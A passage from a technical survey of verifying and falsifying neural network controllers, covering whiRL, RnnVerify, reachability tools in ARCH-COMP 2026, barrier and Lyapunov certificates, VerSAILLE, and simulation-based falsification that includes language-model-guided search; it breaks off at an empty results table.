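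Consecutive inputs overlap because the ten-decision history moves along by one place at each step, so each step replaces only three of the 30 numbers. Five steps therefore involve 42 different numbers instead of 150, which makes the search much smaller.

The requirements concern excellent and poor conditions. Delays are close to their minimum in both, but all the data arrives in excellent conditions and at most half arrives in poor ones, as happens when a connection discards excess data instead of storing it. Eliyahu and colleagues count network copies, so their k = 1 is a single decision. They let a run start from any input within the network's range, so a counterexample cannot begin in an unreachable state.

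| Requirement | whiRL (2021) | whiRL 2.0 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent: eventually change the rate | No violation up to k = 10 | Not listed separately |
| Excellent: eventually raise the rate | Violated at k = 2 | Reported as proved at k = 2, in seconds |
| Poor: lower the rate at once | Violated at k = 1 | Not tested again |
| Poor: eventually lower the rate | No violation up to k = 8, timeout at k = 9 and 10 | Proved at k = 5, in about 4.5 hours |

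The requirement to lower the rate at once is a safety property. In the counterexample, Aurora keeps its rate unchanged despite heavy losses. The other three are liveness properties, so a violation is an infinite run in which the desired action never happens. The first version of whiRL looks for a cycle, a sequence of states without that action that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever:

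```
I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)
and not G(x₁) and … and not G(xₖ)
and (xₖ = x₁ or … or xₖ = xₖ₋₁)
```

G describes the good states. For the last requirement, a state is not good when conditions are poor and the output is zero or more. This query can find violations but cannot prove that there are none, because there might be a longer cycle or an infinite run that never returns to exactly the same state.

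To prove such requirements, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tool to whiRL 2.0. It alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, raising k until one of them gives a definite answer or time runs out. For liveness, it drops the starting condition and the cycle:

```
T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)
and not G(x₁) and … and not G(xₖ)
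```

If this query is UNSAT, no run contains k consecutive states without a good one. The result at k = 5 means that in poor conditions Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions. This is stronger than the original requirement because it sets a deadline. It also covers runs of every length, although the earlier search for cycles timed out after 24 hours at k = 9. A SAT answer would have been inconclusive, because Aurora could still lower its rate after five decisions without a reduction.

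The two papers contradict each other on whether Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues found a cycle in which Aurora lowers its rate to the minimum and then stays there. This cycle contains sequences of every length without an increase, so the query that Amir and colleagues report as UNSAT should have been SAT. Amir and colleagues also write that the first version of whiRL could not verify the two requirements they proved. This fits "eventually change the rate", which was still open, better than "eventually raise the rate", which already had a counterexample. Slides about whiRL 2.0, *scalable drl*, list changing and raising the rate as separate requirements. The proof at k = 2 may therefore be of the weaker requirement, that Aurora eventually changes its rate, although the paper's appendix gives an increase as the desired output.

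Amir and colleagues also used binary search to bound how much Aurora can lower its rate in excellent conditions, where it sometimes wrongly does so. They fixed the input ranges and posed the query "the output is at most b", which is SAT for b = 0 and UNSAT for a sufficiently negative b. Lowering b only removes solutions, so the answer changes at a single threshold, which the search locates within seconds. The resulting bound holds for every input in the range and therefore at every step of every run in excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues call it an invariant, but they did not need to show that the system stays within some set. For this reason, Zhou and Tripakis describe the check as weaker than the one for an inductive invariant.

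In a second search, Amir and colleagues looked for the level of data loss above which Aurora always lowers its rate. They ran it on several controllers that they had trained on the same data to similar average rewards. Despite these similar rewards, the controllers failed in different situations. Some failed only when the largest loss ratio in the recent history was at least twice the smallest, while for others the absolute size of the ratios mattered.

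### Pensieve and DeepRM

Pensieve chooses the resolution of each four-second piece of an online video. One of its inputs is the number of remaining pieces, which falls at every step, so the system can never return to an earlier state and the query for cycles will never find one. Eliyahu and colleagues instead looked for a fixed number of consecutive poor choices. They found videos of up to 36 seconds in which downloads were fast but Pensieve chose the lowest resolution for every piece after the first. In sequences of up to eight steps, they found no violation of the opposite requirement, that slow downloads should eventually lead to a low resolution.

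Amir and colleagues report proving this second requirement at k = 1 in about 20 minutes. The appendix shows that each query sets the last eight download times to the same value, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, so the result does not cover downloads whose speed varies from piece to piece. The proof also rules out only the highest resolution, whereas Eliyahu and colleagues counted anything above the lowest as bad.

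DeepRM assigns jobs to a cluster of computers. The first version of whiRL found cases in which it tried to start a job when no processors or memory were free. Amir and colleagues then let the 20 inputs for processor and memory use take any value from 0 to 1, and considered a queue of five identical jobs, either all small or all large. They proved in seconds that the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting, so it never waits with such a queue, even when the cluster is full. This proof showed that the earlier counterexamples were typical of DeepRM's behaviour, which a single SAT answer could not have shown.

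### Later tools

These networks were small even in 2021, and later tools have used verification earlier in development to guide training. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) describes Reinfier, which reads requirements over k steps from a short script and searches for the values at which the verifier's answer changes. For instance, if a controller's output should be positive, Reinfier might find that it is only guaranteed to stay above −5. After more training, that bound might rise to −2, so the engineer can see progress before the requirement holds. A companion tool, Reintrainer, uses the gap between the guaranteed and required values to adjust the rewards, and stops when the verifier has proved every requirement.

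*Canopy* (2024) applies a similar idea to Orca, another learned congestion controller. The verifier measures how far the controller is from provably meeting a requirement, and training uses this measurement. If training succeeds, it produces a proof along with the controller.

Other tools train a second network to describe the invariant. A barrier certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state. V is below a chosen threshold for every starting state and above it for every bad state, and no step takes V from below the threshold to above it. The states where V is below the threshold then form an invariant. For the example loop, V(x) = x with a threshold of 0.9 is enough.

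Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, find V in a loop. One program trains a network on sampled states, and a solver then searches the whole state space for a state that breaks the conditions. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the training data and tries again. Training alone does not prove that the conditions hold, since they may fail between the samples. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls certificates that a solver has checked in this way "neural proofs". *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a sound method for recovering an invariant from a trained candidate, though the method may return nothing.

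Wooding and colleagues also relax the conditions on V, much as k-induction relaxes ordinary induction. V may rise by up to a small amount ε in one step, but after k steps it must be no higher than before. Bad states must have values above (k − 1)ε, so a temporary rise cannot take the system into one. The solver works on equations derived from one recorded run of the system. The proof therefore assumes that the recording is free of noise and that the engineers have listed every kind of term in the true equations.

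Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give a theorem that a certificate of this kind exists exactly when the system is safe. So when k-induction fails on a safe system, as it does on the example loop, the problem is the choice of invariant, but the theorem does not provide a way to find a better one.

Monotonicity can make the search much easier. In the loop, a higher x never leads to a lower x′, so checking the step from 0.9 covers every lower state too. Alavi and colleagues use this property in systems with many variables, where they need to check only the boundaries of finitely many cells. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their method needs only a simulator, but the engineer must already know that the system is monotone. Raising any variable of a bad state must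 also give another bad state.

Knowing how large an invariant could be can also be useful. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies the set of all states from which some choice of control keeps a system within its limits forever. The paper computes one set inside it and another around it. Some controller can keep the system safe if it starts in the inner set, but none can if it starts outside the outer set.

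### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has a memory that carries values from one run to the next, so it can depend on its past even if its outputs never affect its surroundings. Unrolling works here too, with each copy's memory connected to the next copy. A sequence of k inputs then gives an ordinary feedforward network k times the size.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid the copies by using an invariant. Their smallest example has one memory value m, which starts at 0, and each run computes

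m′ = ReLU(m + x)

where the input x lies between −3 and 3. The output is m′, and the requirement is that it stays below 16 for five runs. A suitable invariant is that before run t, m is at most 3(t − 1). This holds before the first run, when both sides are 0. Each run adds at most 3, so if it holds before one run, it also holds before the next. One copy of the network, with m as an extra input within this limit, then shows that the output is at most 15.

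Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for invariants in which each memory value lies between two multiples of t − 1. With one memory value, it chooses the limits by binary search, loosening a limit that is not an invariant and tightening one that is an invariant but too weak to prove the requirement. With several memory values in a layer, loosening one limit can invalidate another, so the tool uses mixed-integer programming to choose all the limits together.

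Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on networks that identify a speaker from a voice recording. For a sequence of 180 steps on a small network, it finished in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling timed out after 24 hours. On six larger networks with about 220 neurons each, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 requirements and left the other 931 undecided. Each proof shows only that a small change to the input cannot make the second most likely speaker overtake the first, so one of the other 18 speakers could still do so.

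RnnVerify proved fewer requirements for longer sequences because its limits keep growing while the real memory values usually level off. Suppose the example network instead computes m′ = ReLU(0.5m + x), with the same inputs. Then m never reaches 6, but a limit proportional to the number of runs must allow 3 after the first run, so it allows 300 after a hundred. The constant limit "m is at most 6" is also an invariant, since 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6, but RnnVerify cannot express it.

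Errors that build up over a sequence are still a problem in recent work. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce them by splitting cases, as branch and bound does for a single run. Splitting at every time step would take too much computation, so they rank the steps by their influence on the result and split only at the highest-ranked ones. On image and handwriting benchmarks, this method proved more requirements than the same bounds without splitting.

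*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) develops interval bounds that hold for inputs of any length. Verifiers that unroll a network bound it for one length at a time, with computation that grows with the length, and their results do not cover other lengths. The paper applies its bounds to selective state-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network in which the current input controls how the memory changes.

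## Enclosing every behaviour of a network in a feedback loop

Reachability analysis follows a set of starting states through a feedback loop at once. At each step it computes a set that contains every state the system could then be in. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe up to the last step computed. The method works with one copy of the network at a time, so it avoids the single very large query that unrolling a long run produces. However, the sets are over-approximations, and the error in each carries over to the next.

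### Computing reachable sets

The analysis repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with a set of initial states, usually a range for each variable.
2. Bound the controller's output over this set, with the same methods as for a single run.
3. Push the set through the dynamics. The result must contain every state that the system can reach in one step from any state in the set, with any output inside the bounds.
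4. Test whether the new set overlaps the unsafe set. If it does, the proof fails.
5. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new set, until the time limit.

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) combine steps 2 and 3. They write the controller and the dynamics as a single function and bound it with α,β-CROWN.

A small loop shows how the error grows. The state is one number x, and a network steers it towards zero:

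```
u  = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x)
x′ = x + u
```

The network's output always equals −0.5x, so x halves at every step. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1, and values beyond 2 in either direction are unsafe. Interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, so x′ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Repeating this gives:

| Step | True range of x | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
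| 2 | −0.25 to 0.25 | −2.25 to 2.25 |
| 10 | about −0.001 to 0.001 | about −57.7 to 57.7 |

The computed range overlaps the unsafe set at step 2, although every run stays between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic pairs x = 1 with u = 0.5, but the network outputs −0.5 at x = 1. Linear bounds avoid this error because they keep u as a function of x.

The shape used to enclose the states causes a second kind of error. Suppose a state with two variables rotates by 45 degrees at each step. A square of states then becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright square around the diamond is 1.41 times as wide as the original. If each step starts from the previous step's enclosing square, the computed square is 16 times as wide as the original after eight steps, although the real states are back where they began. Tools therefore use more flexible shapes than boxes, such as sets described by polynomials.

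Splitting the initial set also helps, because each piece starts with a smaller range. In the example, interval arithmetic alone can prove safety for 10 steps with 29 equal pieces, but it takes 1,663 for 20 steps. The number of pieces also multiplies with each variable, so it matters which range a tool splits. The simplest rule is to halve the widest range. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each range's width by its coefficient in the linear bound and halve the range with the largest product.

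If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the requirement may still hold, because the overlap may contain only states that the system can't reach. To refute the requirement, a tool must find a starting state whose run breaks it. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, simulates random runs first. If one of them breaks the requirement, CORA encloses that single run with reachability analysis, because numerical errors in the simulation could have caused the apparent violation.

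### The 2026 competition on neural network controllers

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes that year's edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. In most of the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between, while the rest of the system follows differential equations. The tools must therefore also enclose the states between readings.

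The table gives verdicts and times for three of the tools. The fourth, immrax, treats the controller as acting continuously, so its results are not directly comparable.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Unknown, 6 s | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
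| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | Violated, 6 s | Violated, 1 s | Violated, 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown, 95 s | No result | Unknown |

The quadrotor is a small drone with 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. It must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds and stay there. For this kind of requirement, the whole computed set must lie inside the goal. CORA proved the requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, had to split the initial set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the six starting ranges to a hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

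The double pendulum has two linked arms, and a controller tries to keep them upright. The names of its two controllers are misleading here, because the "more robust" one fails. It has a stricter requirement, to keep all four state variables between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. The other controller only has to keep them between −1.7 and 2, though for a full second. The verdicts therefore don't show which controller is better. CROWN-Reach found the counterexample by starting every variable at 1.3, the top of its initial range. It used 225 boxes to prove that the other controller meets its requirement, while JuliaReach used 72 but took 12 times as long.

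No tool solved the docking benchmark. A spacecraft approaches another one, and its speed must stay below a limit that depends on the distance between them:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The narrow margin probably contributes too, since the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396 and the limit at the closest starting position is 0.403. Overestimating the speed by 2% is therefore enough to cause an overlap. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set "explodes over time". When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, the highest starting speed fell to 0.198 and the tool proved the requirement in seven seconds.

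Training can make a large difference to these times. The two navigation controllers have the same structure and the same task, steering a robot past an obstacle to a goal, but one was trained using whole sets of states instead of individual points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster than the other, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for it, compared with 640 for the other.

None of these controllers has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, whereas tools that analyse single runs can handle some networks with millions of parameters. Long runs with frequent control steps are especially hard to verify. In the cart-pole benchmark, where a cart balances a pole by moving back and forth, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement extends to 10 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA proved the requirement only after its developers had cut each starting range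 to 40% of its width, leaving under 3% of the original volume of starting states. The verdicts in 2026 were almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach had cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### An aircraft benchmark where the pilot decides the verdict

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu advises turns. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation, and scores nine advisories. The system gives the pilot the advisory with the highest score.

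In the competition's scenario, the pilot is descending towards the other aircraft, which is 129 to 133 feet below. The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart in altitude at each of the next 10 seconds. The pilot's response to an advisory can vary. After "do not descend", for example, the upward acceleration can be g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

The full requirement covers every choice the pilot could make. Three choices a second give up to 59,049 sequences over 10 seconds, so the competition also allows two simpler versions. In one, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. In the other, the pilot always picks the worst, meaning the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on every case, and neither needed more than 0.4 seconds for any of them:

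| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| −22.5 | Proved safe | Violated |
| −25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 | Violated | Violated |

At −22.5, the verdict depends entirely on the assumption about the pilot, and a few feet of separation are enough to change it. Suppose the aircraft start 129 feet apart and the system advises "do not descend" from the first second. With the middle acceleration, the separation falls to 102.8 feet after two seconds and then grows. With the weakest acceleration, it falls to 97.7 feet after three seconds.

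The full requirement covers all choices of acceleration, so the violation at −22.5 refutes it. The proof for the middle acceleration applies only to a pilot who always chooses that acceleration. Even the proof for the worst acceleration at −19.5 may not cover every pilot, because a different choice in one second changes the network's input in the next, which may change its advice.

A violation here is also less serious than a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The requirement considers only altitude, and the scenario starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. When their vertical separation falls below 100 feet after three seconds, they still have 22 seconds to move apart.

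### Certificates for unlimited time

A proof by reachable sets normally covers behaviour only up to a fixed time horizon. Certificates remove this limit by reducing a claim about infinite traces to queries about a single step. A barrier certificate does this for safety, because the states where its value is low form an invariant set, which the system cannot leave once inside.

A Lyapunov function V does the same for stability, the claim that a system settles at a target state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system reaches the target. In the earlier example loop, x′ = 0.5x + 4·ReLU(x − 0.8), the target is 0. If x starts between 0 and 0.9, V(x) = x works because x falls toward zero at every step.

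Verifiers usually accept a box of inputs, and a certificate may be valid in only part of the box. In this loop, V does not fall everywhere between 0 and 1, since a step from 0.95 leads to 1.075. Li and colleagues therefore write the condition as an implication: if V(x) is below some level, then V must fall. For a level of 0.9, a violation would satisfy

0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and V(x) ≤ 0.9 and V(x′) ≥ V(x)

This query is still SAT because at x = 0 the system stays where it is and V does not change. If the engineer adds the constraint V(x) ≥ 0.01, the query becomes UNSAT. This result shows that V(x) falls below 0.01, but the system's behaviour below that level needs a separate argument.

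Li and colleagues also use a small tolerance to deal with the target state. In one of their examples, the verifier has to prove that

V(x′) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001

V must then fall whenever it exceeds 0.00001. For a practical controller, settling that close to the target may be good enough.

LSNC-ReLU, the drone-stability benchmark in the verification competition, uses queries of this form. Each query covers a ring of states in which V lies between two levels. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's designers chose the rings at random. Even if a tool returned UNSAT for every ring, those results would prove the drone stable only if the rings left no gaps. The designers also replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network, so any proof applies to that approximation.

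These queries are hard because they cover a large region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give useless bounds on large regions, while general-purpose logical solvers scale poorly. The paper's method also uses bounds on the first and second derivatives, which makes each subproblem take slightly longer but leaves far fewer of them to solve.

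### The cersyve benchmark

The cersyve benchmark applies single-step queries to safety. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes each safety limit by a function h that is positive in unsafe states. For a robot near an obstacle, h could be the minimum safe distance minus the actual distance. The ideal certificate V(x) is the highest value h takes on the run starting from state x. If V(x) is zero or less, that run stays safe forever.

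Computing V exactly is usually impractical, so Yang and colleagues train a network to approximate it. The approximation may be wrong, but it is still a valid certificate if two queries are UNSAT:

| What to show | Query |
|---|---|
| Every state in the region is safe | V(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) > 0 |
| No step leaves the region | V(x) ≤ 0 and V(x′) > 0 |

The second query contains two copies of V, with the controller and the dynamics between them. Both queries cover the whole state space. Verification could take more than two hours even for a fairly small certificate network with four state variables.

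Training alternates with verification, as it does for barrier certificates, because specialised training alone is often too conservative or gives no formal guarantee (*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, 2025). A verifier finds only one counterexample at a time, so Yang and colleagues first use a faster gradient search to remove most counterexamples, and start the verifier only when that search finds almost none.

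Training on counterexamples can shrink the region, because the easiest way to satisfy both conditions is to make V positive in more states. If V is positive everywhere, both queries are UNSAT, but the certificate covers no states. Yang and colleagues saw the region disappear in some experiments. They counter this by also training the network to include safe states from which one step leads into the region.

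They obtained verified certificates for all nine of their control tasks, which have two to six state variables. In seven tasks, a ReLU network replaces nonlinear dynamics or a nonlinear safety limit. As with LSNC-ReLU, those proofs cover the approximate system, and extending them to the original would require a bound on the approximation error.

### Reusing a proof about safe actions

For some systems, control theory already provides a proof of which actions are safe, so engineers don't have to train a certificate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that transfers such a proof to a neural network.

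Their main example is a car following another one that drives at constant speed. The proof describes an invariant, in which the car can still avoid a collision by braking fully:

distance > 0 and distance ≥ v² / (2B)

Here v is the speed relative to the car in front and B is the strongest possible braking. Under the proof, full braking is always permitted, and any other acceleration is permitted if the car could still stop in time after holding it for 0.1 seconds. Any controller that takes only permitted actions is safe forever. VerSAILLE therefore needs only one query about the network, which searches for a state in the invariant where the network's action is not permitted. If the query is UNSAT, no such state exists and the safety proof applies to the network.

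The query contains terms such as v², which most neural network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues wrote a second method, Mosaic, to solve it:

1. Add linear constraints that over-approximate the nonlinear ones.
2. Divide the query into simpler queries with only linear constraints, and give these to an ordinary verifier.
3. For each counterexample, find the surrounding region in which every ReLU keeps the same case. The network is a single linear function there.
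4. Check whether this region contains a violation of the original nonlinear constraints. If it doesn't, discard it.

The last check is manageable because its only unknowns are the network's inputs, no matter how many neurons the network has. It also makes the method complete by removing every false alarm that the approximation caused.

On a car controller with four layers of 64 ReLUs, Mosaic found unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network, starting some of the runs in the unsafe regions. Mosaic then took 124 seconds to prove the retrained network safe for unlimited time, except in a small area where the cars almost touch. Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools that compute reachable sets, on 0.009% of the same states. Only NNV produced a proof, which took 711 seconds and covered 0.1 seconds of driving.

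Teuber and colleagues also applied the two methods to VerticalCAS, with larger networks than in ARCH-COMP. They considered other aircraft in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, whereas the competition's scenario covers a band of four feet. They proved that the advice is safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. For "do not climb", the linear approximation alone produced false alarms, so the proof depended on the exact check.

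The network can give unsafe advice after each of the six stronger advisories. Mosaic took about four to five and a half hours per network to list every unsafe region, and each network had between 5,259 and 49,428 of them. In one case, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds after the reversal.

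The two proofs do not show that the whole system is safe. Once the advisory changes, a different network gives the next one, and that network may be one of the six that can give unsafe advice. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories. When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found counterexamples even after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend".

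## Searching for unsafe sequences by simulation

In falsification, a program simulates the system on one input after another, searching for a trace that breaks the requirement and using the results so far to choose the next input. This requires only a way to run the system, whereas reachability analysis requires a mathematical description of the whole loop, including the network's weights.

### Margin-guided search

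Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, describe the standard procedure for requirements in signal temporal logic:

1. Describe the input signal with a few numbers and choose values for them.
2. Simulate the system on that input.
3. Compute the trace's margin, which is negative if the trace violates the requirement.
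4. If the margin is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, let an optimiser propose new values that it expects to lower the margin, and return to step 2.
6. If the simulation budget runs out first, report that the search found nothing.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with the automatic-transmission benchmark, where the speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The input consists of seven throttle values and three brake values, spread evenly over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves. With no braking, full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the margin is about 0.4. Full throttle at all seven points gives a top speed of 120.2 and a margin of about −0.2, so this input is a counterexample.

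Guiding the search by the margin can save many simulations. Suppose the loop x′ = 0.5x + 4·ReLU(x − 0.8) starts with x between 0 and 0.93, and x must stay at or below 1 for two steps. Only starting values above about 0.9185, or 1/81 of the range, lead to a violation, so random sampling needs 81 simulations on average to find one. A search that starts at 0.5 and moves up by 0.2 at a time finds margins of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Its next move takes it to the upper limit of 0.93, where the margin is −0.2325. This search takes four simulations, or five if it first tries moving down.

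The established tools Breach and S-TaLiRo apply this procedure to models in Simulink, the standard simulation software in much of industry. They need neither the system's equations nor the network's weights, so the network's size and type affect only how long each simulation takes. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) points out the drawback that a tool can only search for violating inputs, not solve for them.

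### Choosing the next input

Random sampling does not use the margin. It is a good first choice when simulations are fast and violations are common, and it is the only method here for which finding no violation has a simple statistical interpretation.

Gradient methods calculate how the output changes with each input, which requires the network's weights. Many verifiers use one such method, projected gradient descent, to search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Each step takes little more computation than running the network, even with thousands of inputs, so gradients are usually the best choice for a single run.

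Gradient-based searches fail where the output is flat. In the two-input example, y = ReLU(z) − ReLU(2z − 1), where z = x₁ − x₂. When x₁ is less than x₂, both ReLUs are inactive and the gradient is zero, so a search that starts in this half of the input square never moves. From the other half, small steps lead towards z = 0.5, where y is 0.5, which violates requirement A (y ≤ 0.4). A single random start therefore misses the violation half the time, but ten independent starts all miss it only about once in a thousand.

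For a closed loop, the gradient has to pass through the simulator as well as the network, and many simulators can't provide it. Kötz and colleagues therefore train a neural network on recorded traces to predict how the system changes, convert it into short formulas, and use the gradients of those. They also smooth the margin, because the minimum and maximum in its definition have kinks:

min(a₁, …, aₘ) ≈ −(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ))

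With their setting of k = 2, the approximate minimum of two values of 0.1 is about −0.25, although the true minimum is 0.1. A negative result may therefore be a false alarm, so they run every candidate on the original system and compute its exact margin.

On two requirements for the levitating magnet, this method succeeded in all ten attempts, taking 3.0 and 2.4 experiments on average. These figures are hard to compare with the competition's because the competition requires at least 3 seconds between jumps in the reference position. Kötz and colleagues let it change freely within its range, and their counterexamples change it often.

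Simulated annealing needs no gradients. It randomly changes the current input and keeps the change if the margin falls. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the margin, though less often as the search goes on, so it can escape a local minimum that contains no violation. It needs almost no computation between simulations, which suits fast simulators.

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations. It fits a statistical model that predicts the safety margin for untried inputs and the uncertainty of each prediction, then tries inputs where the predicted margin is low or very uncertain. According to Kötz and colleagues, the method scales poorly with the number of input values.

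A surrogate is a fast approximation of the whole system. ARIsTEO, built on S-TaLiRo, fits a surrogate to a few simulations, searches it for a violation, and checks that violation on the original system. If the violation does not occur there, ARIsTEO improves the surrogate and tries again. It is meant for models that take hours to simulate. FlexiFal, the tool in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), can use a neural network or a decision tree as the surrogate.

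A reinforcement learning search builds the input while the simulation runs. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent observes the output after each time step, receives a reward based on the requirement, and chooses the next piece of the input. This approach is most useful when the best next input depends on how the system has just responded, but the agent needs simulations to learn from.

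Some tools for testing networks aim for coverage instead of a low margin. They look for inputs that activate parts of the network that earlier tests did not, on the assumption that wider exploration reveals more errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on this approach and lists the connection between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

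No falsification algorithm works best on every system. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four of them on systems with AI controllers, and each failed to falsify at least one system that another could.

### Language models as falsifiers

Numerical optimisers treat an input as a list of numbers without meaning. In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose the inputs instead. Their prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten attempts. For each attempt, it lists the margin, the moment that determined the margin, and the output at several times. The model returns one new input, which takes one simulation to test.

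With gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, this method ranked first or joint first against the tools from the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements. On six of them, it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten attempts. One was the speed limit of 120, for which random sampling had found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. An open-weight model also succeeded immediately on this requirement, and its output included the reasoning "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

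To find out how much the names contribute, they removed information from the prompt and used gpt-5-nano, an even smaller model. Given only numbered inputs and margins, it needed 25.2 simulations on average for the speed limit and failed in one of ten attempts. With the names and the formula, it needed 1.4 on average and always succeeded. However, on one requirement for a line of five cars, adding the names and the formula reduced its successes from ten in ten attempts to five.

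Names can't explain every immediate success. On a third magnet requirement, which describes in detail how the magnet settles, gpt-5-nano succeeded at once even without names. In the 2026 competition, four conventional tools found no violation of this requirement when each used its own input format. The violation may lie at the edge or in the middle of the input range, where a first guess is likely to fall. A difference in the experimental set-up could also explain the result.

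With gpt-5-mini, the method never falsified four of the requirements and falsified the main magnet requirement in only one of ten attempts, probably in part because it was limited to 100 simulations. GLLMPro, a competition tool that uses the larger gpt-5, had up to 1,500 simulations and falsified that requirement in all ten attempts, with a median of 113 simulations. Both models are from 2025. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that larger models with more reasoning generally did better, so newer models may need fewer simulations.

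On the transmission benchmark, each step with gpt-5-mini took 82 seconds on average. A conventional optimiser could run many fast simulations in that time, so a language model is most worthwhile when simulations are slow or need a lot of compute.

### Results of the 2026 falsification competition

Eight tools took part in ARCH-COMP's falsification category in 2026. Each made ten attempts per requirement, usually with a limit of 1,500 simulations for each attempt. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, had a limit of 100. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, had to share 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model.

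Most benchmarks came in two versions. In one, each tool chose how to describe its input signals. In the other, the organisers fixed the format, usually a signal made of a set number of constant pieces. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed by the median number of simulations in those attempts. A dash means there was no result.

| Benchmark and input format | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
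|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
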